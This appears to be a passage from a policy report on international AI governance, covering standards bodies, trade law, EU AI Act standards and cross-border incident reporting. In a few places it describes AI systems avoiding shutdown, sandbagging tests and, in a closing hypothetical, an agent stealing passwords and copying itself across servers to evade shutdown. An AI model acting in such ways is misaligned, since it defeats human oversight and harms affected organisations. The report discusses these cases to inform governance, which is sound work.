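|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, or another party with the right to propose, submits an outline or a first draft | 12-week ballot, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with at least five of them nominating experts |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | No fixed time | Consensus in the group |
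| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the committee's chair |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | No vote |

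Committees can reach consensus without unanimity. The chair must try to resolve "sustained opposition" from an important group, but can go ahead if that fails. In the two later ballots, if all 39 members and no observers voted, ten votes against, just over a quarter, could stop a draft. The United States and China together could not stop one without other members. If each member independently had the 5% chance of objecting used earlier, a draft would pass more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 14% if every member had a veto. A vote against a draft also counts only if the national body gives technical reasons, so a government with a purely political objection would need to find a technical one.

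The comment period and the three ballots normally take at least 38 weeks, and drafting takes much longer. ISO/IEC staff cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, took nearly 40 months. Work began in August 2020, and the committee had a draft ready in November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC published the standard in December 2023, four months after it was due, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2023).

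If AI systems keep improving at software tasks at the rate the UN's scientific panel reported, by the end of a 36-month standards project they could handle tasks 35 to 500 times as long as they could at the start. Committees usually wait five years before revising a standard. A committee in a hurry can publish its working draft as a "publicly available specification", which has less agreement behind it than a full standard.

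Published standards are voluntary. A company may adopt one because customers ask for it, and then pay an auditor to certify that it complies. National bodies can also reissue the text as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards did so in July 2024 with *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and Slovenia's SIST followed in May 2026 with *Information technology* (2026), its edition of the European version. A health ministry can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers by buying only from certified ones. Lawmakers can refer to standards too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but does not specify which ones to follow.

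### Why some standards are harder to agree

Vocabulary standards are the easiest to write. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". Experts may argue for months over a definition, but a company that preferred different wording can easily adopt the agreed one.

Standards for management processes cost more to follow, because companies have to hire staff, keep records and pay auditors. But they are fairly easy to agree on, since each company decides how much risk to accept. A bank and a chatbot developer can follow the same process and reach different decisions.

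Measurement standards describe how to test something, and here the experts' choices begin to affect who passes. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) traces the steps from a law to a certificate. A law may require an AI system to be fair, but somebody still has to define fairness in a standard, write a test procedure, build the tools and certify the result. The existing test procedures listed in the paper include ISO/IEC TS 4213, for the accuracy of systems that sort things into classes, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, for the robustness of neural networks.

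Dangerous behaviour in a frontier model is harder to measure than accuracy. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries 10 times has about a 10% chance of seeing such an answer, and one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. If a standard fails any model that gives a single dangerous answer, the number of attempts largely decides whether this model passes. Developers will want few attempts and can defend that by saying testing is expensive.

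Risk thresholds are the hardest thing to agree on because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it. Even neighbouring countries with similar values set different limits. British safety regulators treat a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a hazardous plant may impose on a member of the public, and expect operators to reduce it further where practicable. Dutch rules limit the yearly risk of death at new homes near such plants to 1 in a million. Engineers have largely avoided this argument in international standards. IEC 61508, which covers safety systems for industrial equipment, defines four levels of reliability, and governments and companies decide which level a factory needs. At the highest level, a system that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

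Thresholds can also shift sales between competitors. When the UN panel reported, the best AI agent had scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws. If a standard barred the general release of any model scoring above 80%, the leading company would have to hold its model back, while a rival whose model scored 79% could keep selling it. The leading company would oppose the standard and the rival might support it, whatever either believed about the danger. Developers near the limit would also have a reason to train their models to do badly on the test.

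China has thresholds for AI because a single government could impose them. Its national committee on cybersecurity standards published requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. A company has to put at least 1,000 questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Any country could easily copy the percentages, but not the definition of an unacceptable answer, because it includes inciting the subversion of state power and damaging the country's image.

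### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. A company that adopts it first decides which of its activities its AI management system will cover. Its leaders write an AI policy and name the people responsible. Staff then assess the risks and the possible effects on people outside the company. They choose safeguards from a list of 38 and record why they left any out. The company audits itself regularly and corrects the problems it finds. If it wants a certificate, outside auditors read the records, interview staff and return every year.

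Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate. A customer could learn from it that the company has a working system for managing AI risks, but not whether a particular Claude model can help someone make a biological weapon, how often its safeguards fail, or what test result would make Anthropic cancel a release. The auditors examine how the company handles these questions, not the model. Anthropic could have kept its certificate whether it limited access to Mythos, as it did in April 2026, or released the model to everyone.

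The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer could stop a release if there is a 1% chance that the model gives serious help to terrorists, another could accept a 10% chance, and both could be certified. The standard is more useful after something goes wrong, because an investigator will find a record of who assessed the risk, what they concluded and who approved the release. It is also useful to a hospital or bank that uses AI but has never had a system for managing it. For frontier models, it would have to work alongside measurements and thresholds, which ISO/IEC members find much harder to write.

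### The ITU's record

The ITU has a fast and a slow route for approving standards. In the fast one, described in ITU's *Standards approval*, experts agree that a draft is ready and staff post it online for four weeks. If nobody raises more than editorial points, the draft becomes a standard. Otherwise the experts revise it and post it for three more weeks. Once a draft is written, approval takes two months on average, and the ITU approves the vast majority of its standards this way. Companies that belong to the ITU have the same opportunities to comment as governments.

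Drafts with policy or regulatory implications must take the slow route, in which only governments decide. Under the rules of the ITU (2024), members get at least three months' notice of the deciding meeting, and 70% of the governments that reply must agree to consider the draft there. At the meeting, a single government can stop the draft by opposing it, or it can instead abstain or record a reservation. A threshold for dangerous AI abilities would almost certainly have regulatory implications. The United States or China could therefore block it alone at the ITU, but would need nine allies in a full vote of SC 42's participating members.

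The ITU has been most successful in radio. Every three or four years governments revise a treaty, the Radio Regulations, that divides the spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. A country that plans a transmitter likely to affect its neighbours notifies the ITU and works out any conflicts with them. ITU staff then enter the frequency in a master register, which gives the country a claim to protection from interference by later users. Governments mostly comply without inspectors or fines, because a country that broadcasts on a neighbour's frequency disrupts its own signal as well as the neighbour's.

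The system works less well when a government wants to cause interference. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board traced disruption of several European countries' satellites to ground stations in Russia and asked Russia to stop, but the Board cannot impose penalties. A hidden AI training run would be closer to this case than to ordinary broadcasting, because the country breaking the rules would benefit from doing so.

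ITU members did much worse when they tried to extend the organization's authority to the internet. In December 2012 they met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The final text included short articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and an attached resolution encouraged the ITU to do more on internet matters. Supporters considered these provisions harmless, but the United States and its allies feared that governments would use them to justify censorship. The ITU usually works by consensus, but near the end Iran called for a vote on a sentence about states' access to telecommunication services. The sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty.

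Of the 144 countries entitled to sign in Dubai, 89 did so:

| Signed in Dubai (89) | Did not sign in Dubai (55) |
|---|---|
| Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria, Indonesia, Mexico, Turkey, South Korea, Singapore and others | The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, the members of the EU, India, Kenya and others |

Democracies were on both sides. South Korea and Mexico signed despite their close ties to Washington, while India and Kenya did not. The new treaty took effect in 2015, but only between the countries that accepted it, and the others kept applying the 1988 version. The majority had won the vote, but the home governments of most of the world's largest internet companies stayed outside the treaty.

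The same dispute later reached the ITU's technical work. In September 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations presented "New IP", a proposal to redesign the basic rules for moving data across the internet. They argued that the existing rules would not support future uses such as holograms and remote surgery. Critics in Europe and the United States objected that the design could make it easier for a network operator, or a government behind it, to cut off a user. They also thought the work belonged in the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers that maintains the existing rules. The ITU's study groups did not adopt the proposal.

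In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were helping to shape ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The United States had put Dahua on a trade blacklist in October over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own, so a company that gets its specifications into those standards gains an advantage in those markets.

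Critics have accused the ITU of letting weak or politically motivated proposals through, and some large American companies have stopped taking part, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. On the fast route, silence during the four weeks counts as approval, so a poor draft is more likely to pass without those companies' engineers there to object.

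Governments that attend can still block proposals they dislike. At the ITU's standards assembly in 2024, members failed to agree on wording that seemed to call for government involvement in managing internet addresses, according to the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet governance. The assembly did adopt its first resolution on AI. The ITU is well placed to set standards for AI inside telecommunication networks, because it has the engineers and its members all want equipment that works together. Agarwal and Nene cite one such standard, which grades how intelligently a mobile network manages itself. A standard for what a frontier model may do would reopen the argument from Dubai about how far governments should control information technology.

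### How trade law gives standards force

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make it risky for a government to ignore international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal such as safety. Under Article 2.5, a rule that serves such a goal and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other countries can try to prove otherwise.

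A trade dispute over sardines shows how strong this duty is. The European Union allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". Peru exported a related Pacific species and pointed to an international food standard that let sellers call it sardines if they added its origin or species. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, and the EU changed its rule the next year. The EU had argued that the food standard did not count because the body that set it had not adopted it by consensus. The judges rejected this, so a government can come under pressure to follow a standard it voted against.

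Suppose Kenya requires hospital devices containing AI to pass a safety test. If it copies the test from an ISO/IEC standard, exporters will have trouble challenging the rule. If it writes a stricter test, an exporting country could argue that the international standard was sufficient. Weak standards can therefore hold back strict regulators as well as help poorly funded ones. Kenya would have a good defence if the only relevant standard were ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate for a supplier's management is little evidence that the device works.

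The duty is much weaker for frontier models. The agreement covers goods, but a model such as ChatGPT is more like a service because most people use it over the internet. The WTO's separate agreement on services requires only that members take international standards into account in some disputes. Governments can also invoke national security. Since December 2019, the losing side in a WTO case has been able to avoid a final ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which lacks enough judges because the United States blocked new appointments.

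Public purchasing offers another route. Members of the WTO's procurement agreement, which include the United States and the EU but not China, should base their technical requirements on international standards where these exist. In September 2026, G20 ministers affirmed that standards should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, but left consumers to decide which AI models serve them best.

### Europe's late standards

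The EU relies on standards more than any other large regulator of AI. Its AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act leaves the technical details to "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission requests from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without a listed standard, each company has to work out how to comply and then convince the regulator.

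The work has run far behind schedule, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| May 2026 | The Parliament and the member states postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the standards are missing |
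| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission gives EN 18286 legal effect |
| December 2027 | New start date for rules on uses such as hiring and policing, originally August 2026 |
| August 2028 | New start date for rules on AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally August 2027 |

EN 18286 covers only quality management, meaning the procedures, documents and responsibilities that Article 17 of the Act requires of a company. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". This overstates the effect of a standard with such a narrow scope, which appeared more than three years after the Commission's request. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others, were still unfinished in October. A company can therefore obtain a presumption of conformity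 for its quality management, but not yet for the cybersecurity of its system.

Europe's committee wrote its own management standard, which Adam Leon Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Using ISO/IEC 42001 might have saved time, but SC 42's experts wrote it to help organisations pursue their own objectives responsibly, while EU lawmakers wanted to protect people's health, safety and rights. Companies that sell worldwide may now need to satisfy both standards.

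Standards take a long time partly because volunteers write them and have to answer everyone's objections. The average European standard takes six years, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission also wants clearer deadlines and clearer rules for "common specifications", which it can write itself when a standard is not ready. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to let some late AI standards skip the final vote.

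Setting standards quickly disadvantages people who do not attend the meetings. A large company can pay an engineer to attend for three years, but few charities can. The consumer organisation ANEC did, however, work on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are made, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters because these private documents can decide what the law means in practice.

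By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which most large Western developers have signed, although Meta refused. Signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment, under which a company must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives assurance that it is done properly. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Signatories must do more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including testing their models for specific dangers such as help with biological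 weapons, but they still propose their own limits for acceptable risk.

### Bringing in the safety institutes

Most national standards bodies know little about frontier AI, and the companies that do know about it have an interest in the outcome. AI safety institutes have technical staff and do not sell models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* therefore proposes that the institutes help to write safety standards, working with a different group of countries for each type:

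| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan | High | Low | High | Processes, tests and performance, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, with or without the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
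| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and ways for systems to work together, such as shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the general pattern is convincing. Countries with similar values work on thresholds, all countries work on vocabulary, and the United States and China work on procedures that each would like the other to have. The last example is a poor fit because it gives interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, to the group with the least expertise. The American standards agency NIST listed interpretability among subjects that needed more basic science before anyone could standardise them.

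The Seoul group would also be writing its thresholds without China. If Chinese developers ignored them, American companies would complain of losing sales for nothing. Trade law would not help much either, because in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a standard from a body that new members could join only by invitation was not an international standard. The proposal partly deals with this by having the smaller group submit its finished text to SC 42, whose wider membership could then vote on it. A draft already backed by working tests should move faster than one that starts from an outline.

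The political assumptions behind the proposal have weakened since 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The Seoul group can no longer assume that its members share an approach to risk. The change does at least put standards at the centre of the institute's work. In 2025 NIST, which houses the institute, began a pilot in which NIST staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a preliminary "zero draft" and give it to a standards body. The first subjects included testing and the documentation of models and data. The pilot is close to what the proposal recommended, but one country is running it alone.

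The network of institutes already runs joint tests, which could speed up work on a measurement standard. Under ISO/IEC rules, the network probably could not become a full partner of SC 42, because full partners need a legal identity and it has none. It has a better chance of joining a single working group, where non-profit organisations with relevant expertise can help to write the text but cannot vote or lead the project. Someone else would have to propose the standard. The British institute, for example, could ask Britain's national standards body to submit a method for measuring how often a model's safeguards fail in a set number of attempts. If all 39 members voted, the proposal would need 26 votes and five countries willing to send experts.

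## Reporting incidents and warning other governments

Since no test catches every failure, governments also need reports of what goes wrong after a model's release. These reports serve two purposes, both called "incident reporting". The first is learning, which means finding out from many reports which kinds of AI system fail, how often and why. The second is warning, which means telling officials abroad about one event in time for them to protect themselves. A forum that is good at one can be useless for the other.

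| Step | Learning from many reports | Warning about one event |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Collect reports from companies, users and the press | Notice the event while it is happening |
| Classify | Sort by cause and harm, so that totals mean something | Decide whether it is serious enough to wake people up |
| Notify | File a full report within weeks | Call other governments within hours |
| Check | Investigate the cause, for a year if necessary | Confirm that the event is real |
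| Distribute | Publish, without names if necessary | Send to the governments at risk, perhaps in confidence |
| Act | Change designs, rules and training | Shut down, block or repair |

An official who urgently warns other governments about a runaway AI agent will get some details wrong but can correct them within hours, whereas an investigator who enters the wrong cause in an incident database may mislead its users for years.

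### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD has done more than any other forum to learn from AI incidents. In November 2023 it opened a monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, that searches news articles from around the world. Software groups the articles about one event, labels the event by industry, country and type of harm, and adds it to a public website with entries going back to 2014. Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or other legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that could have caused such harm as hazards and lists them separately.

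The monitor's great advantage is that it needs no cooperation from companies, but it finds only what journalists report. A chatbot that insults a celebrity makes the news in several countries. If the Tigrinya translation that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides" had misled one nurse in one clinic, it probably would not have made the news. Journalists also can't see failures that companies notice and fix in private.

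Totals of AI incidents depend heavily on the counting method. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Stanford University's AI Index reported 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before. The same commentary cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as counting 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July alone. That single month of one kind of incident nearly equals the AI Index's total for all kinds in 2025, so the two groups were clearly counting different things. Neither total shows how often AI fails, because nobody knows how many times people used it. If incidents rose by half while use doubled, there would be fewer incidents per use. Airlines count their flights, so the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could report that accidents rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023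 to 2.56 in 2024.

### What counts as an incident

One problem is that the people who collect reports disagree about what to collect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses, events in which an AI system almost caused harm.

| Who defines it | Does it include near misses? | Deadline for reporting |
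|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a volunteer project | Yes | None; anyone may submit a report |
| OECD | No, though its monitor lists hazards | None |
| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | No | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California's 2025 law ("critical safety incident") | Some, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

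New York's legislators first planned to tie reporting to disasters that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, but then adopted California's definition. Most other places do not legally require anyone to report AI incidents, as Agarwal and Nene pointed out in 2025.

Reporting forms differ as much as the definitions. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which it hopes will become a worldwide reference. It covers how much autonomy the system had, whether several AI systems interacted, and which groups were harmed, such as children or businesses. The European Commission's draft form concentrates on harm to users and on identifying the product by its EU database number and software version. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would add the developer's technical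 documents and a judgement of whether the harm is reversible.

The Commission asks when an incident ended, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from its effects. Counting incidents is even harder. If a model with one fault gives bad advice in 1,000 hospitals, a regulator could record one incident or 1,000. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the unsettled problems.

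Differences in how incidents are defined do more harm than differences in how they are sorted. A database can sort the same event by both its cause and the damage it did, but a definition determines whether a company has to report at all, so a company working in several countries needs to know which one applies. Sidhu and colleagues want regulators to align these legal reporting duties more closely, and offer their own reporting template as a start.

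The OECD could copy the way the Commission's form handles causes. A company first explains briefly what went wrong and the probable cause, then gives the definite cause in a final report. The OECD asks for detailed categories of cause from the beginning, including human error, misuse and excessive trust in the system. A company that has just lost control of an agent should not spend its time on 29 fields that it cannot yet fill in accurately.

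Better reporting forms will not help if nobody notices the failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The evidence is often scattered too, because a model's developer, the cloud company and the business using the model each see only part of what happened. Industries with long experience of danger routinely collect reports of near misses. AI has no widely used equivalent, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres has appealed for more openness about near misses.

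The OECD could fill some of these gaps without new powers. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents reported to it, and European regulators will build up their own records. The OECD could collect such summaries, put them in one format and publish the patterns it finds. It would still have no figures from Chinese regulators, though its software can search Chinese news.

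### How aviation separates learning from blame

Aviation has the best-tested system for learning from accidents across borders. It rests on Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. It notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based, and each may send a representative. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. When they recommend a safety measure to another government, that government has 90 days to explain what it will do or why it will do nothing.

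Annex 13 limits investigators to preventing accidents, so they do not decide who was at fault. Governments must protect witness statements and cockpit recordings unless the need to disclose them outweighs the damage to future investigations. A pilot can therefore admit a mistake with less fear. Courts and prosecutors still deal with blame in separate proceedings, but American law bars lawyers from using the official accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

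The United States treats near misses in a similar way. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually escapes a penalty, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA is a good recipient because it cannot take away anyone's licence. An AI worker may not want to report a near miss to a regulator that could fine the company, but might tell an AI safety institute with no such power.

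Aviation also shows that incident reporting can work reasonably well and still fail to prevent the next disaster. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Within nine days the American aviation regulator had told airlines worldwide how pilots should respond to the fault. Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings on time in November. The regulator's analysts then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 people.

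Copying Annex 13 for AI would require suitable records as well as a rule against blame. Aircraft carry recorders that survive a crash, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that investigators may not be able to reconstruct what a current AI agent did from its memory. An agent's logs may also contain users' private conversations. Governments would have to require suitable records before an incident, which took aviation authorities decades.

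### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

The nuclear and health systems deal with warning other governments. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation on 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, members of the IAEA adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it the same day.

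Negotiators could move quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985 and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for a warning system in May. A government now has to notify other countries "forthwith" if an accident may send dangerous radiation across their borders. It can do so directly or through the IAEA, and has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by data that help those countries predict its effects. Each government names a contact point, and IAEA staff are on call around the clock.

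Complying with the convention is easy for a government that has nothing to hide, and a government that tries to hide a large accident will usually fail because its neighbours have radiation detectors. Smaller releases are easier to deny. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which Olivier Masson and colleagues traced in 2019 to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source. Because the amounts over Europe were harmless, Russia could also argue that it had no duty to tell anyone. The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons either.

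Governments adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had taken about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about the first cases of SARS, a lung disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Under the regulations, officials ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad, and whether other countries may restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start only once officials have assessed the outbreak, so a government that assesses slowly can delay notification without breaking the rule.

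WHO staff need not wait to hear from the government. They can follow up news reports and rumours and ask it to confirm them, and it then has 24 hours to give a first reply. In the early weeks of COVID-19 this right to ask mattered more than the duty to report:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan publish a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO staff find it online |
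| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China reports 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome, which several laboratories had worked out days earlier |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with cases in 18 other countries |

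Governments had a first warning within five days of the Wuhan notice, much sooner than in 2003. But it took nearly three weeks for them to learn what they most needed to know, that the virus spread between people. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that many governments had then wasted February 2020 waiting to see what would happen. The regulations gave the WHO no way to penalise China for its slow answers or other governments for ignoring the alarm.

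An AI warning system would share weaknesses with both. Most AI failures leave no trace that a neighbouring country's detectors could pick up, so a government could hide one more easily than a reactor fire. The most important fact about an escaping AI agent is whether it can copy itself to new machines, and a company or government might withhold that fact while its lawyers and generals discuss it.

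### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create their own channel. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that American officials proposed the system in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later described a first dialogue on AI as part of the same trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments began publishing what they had agreed.

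The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese government wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". CBS News noted that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials evidently did not use it in their own text. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably has no practical effect. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also gave November and added no detail about how the channel would work.

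Neither text defined an incident, set a deadline or named an office to answer calls. According to a Huxiu commentary, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States, while China had not made clear who would answer the line on its side. The commentary also reports that the two governments disagreed about who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want the United States to set that threshold alone.

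The commentary connects the agreement with a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, during fighting between the United States and Iran, American military analysts used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and the two days between the news report and the negotiation are weak evidence of a connection. If the account is right, it is the best argument for having a channel. It would also be a hard first case, because the American military would have had to tell Beijing about its own mistake.

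Chinese commentators expected the November talks to settle the details. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported that the two sides would need to agree on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to do so. It added that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to understand how the risks develop. That is a good argument for a system for learning from incidents. An emergency line will carry few messages, and those will be secret, so it will produce very little to study.

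In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a narrower purpose. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent gave an account of the meeting the next day, and AsiaOne's report of it does not mention the incident channel.

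As of 5 December there was no public report of a separate November round, or of either government using the channel. A caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have held the talks quietly or counted the Shenzhen meeting as the November round. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December, when they could at least name the offices responsible.

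American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The State Department post behind it disappeared too. The new dialogue is part of the trade talks, which have been going on for longer and matter to both presidents. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt it, and trade officials would not be the ones to detect a runaway AI agent.

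### An agent that escapes

Suppose a logistics company in Brazil uses an AI agent to manage its servers. The agent runs on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. One Friday evening an employee tells it to keep a booking system running whatever happens. The agent finds passwords to other accounts, copies itself and the model onto rented servers in Germany, India and the United States, and starts a new copy whenever someone shuts one down. No one intended this, and no one is hurt.

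The UN's scientific panel has reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Huxiu lists a case in which an agent, on its own initiative, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The example is more extreme than either of these, but not implausibly so.

Several companies would see a part of the problem, and each works under different rules:

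| Who | What they notice | What they have to report | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian company | An agent it cannot stop, and an unexpected bill | A leak of personal data, within three working days | Contracts and privacy law |
| Indian data centre | Suspicious activity on its servers | Computer security incidents, to the government within six hours | Customers' confidentiality |
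| German data centre | The same | A significant incident, to the authorities within 24 hours | EU privacy law, which leaves room for sharing technical signs of an attack |
| American cloud company | The same, plus stolen passwords | Depends on the state and the industry | Limits on disclosing the contents of customers' files |
| Chinese developer | Nothing, until someone calls | Flaws in its own products, to the government within two days | A ban on telling most foreigners about software flaws that are not yet public |

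The Brazilian company would probably be the first to know that something is wrong, but it may think a hacker has broken in. The Indian government could be the first to receive an official report, because India requires organizations to report incidents within six hours. None of those affected would know on Friday night that the same agent was active in all four countries. If the agent had used a model that an American company ran on its own servers, that company could have seen every request and cut the agent off, but nobody can do this when the model's weights have been downloaded.

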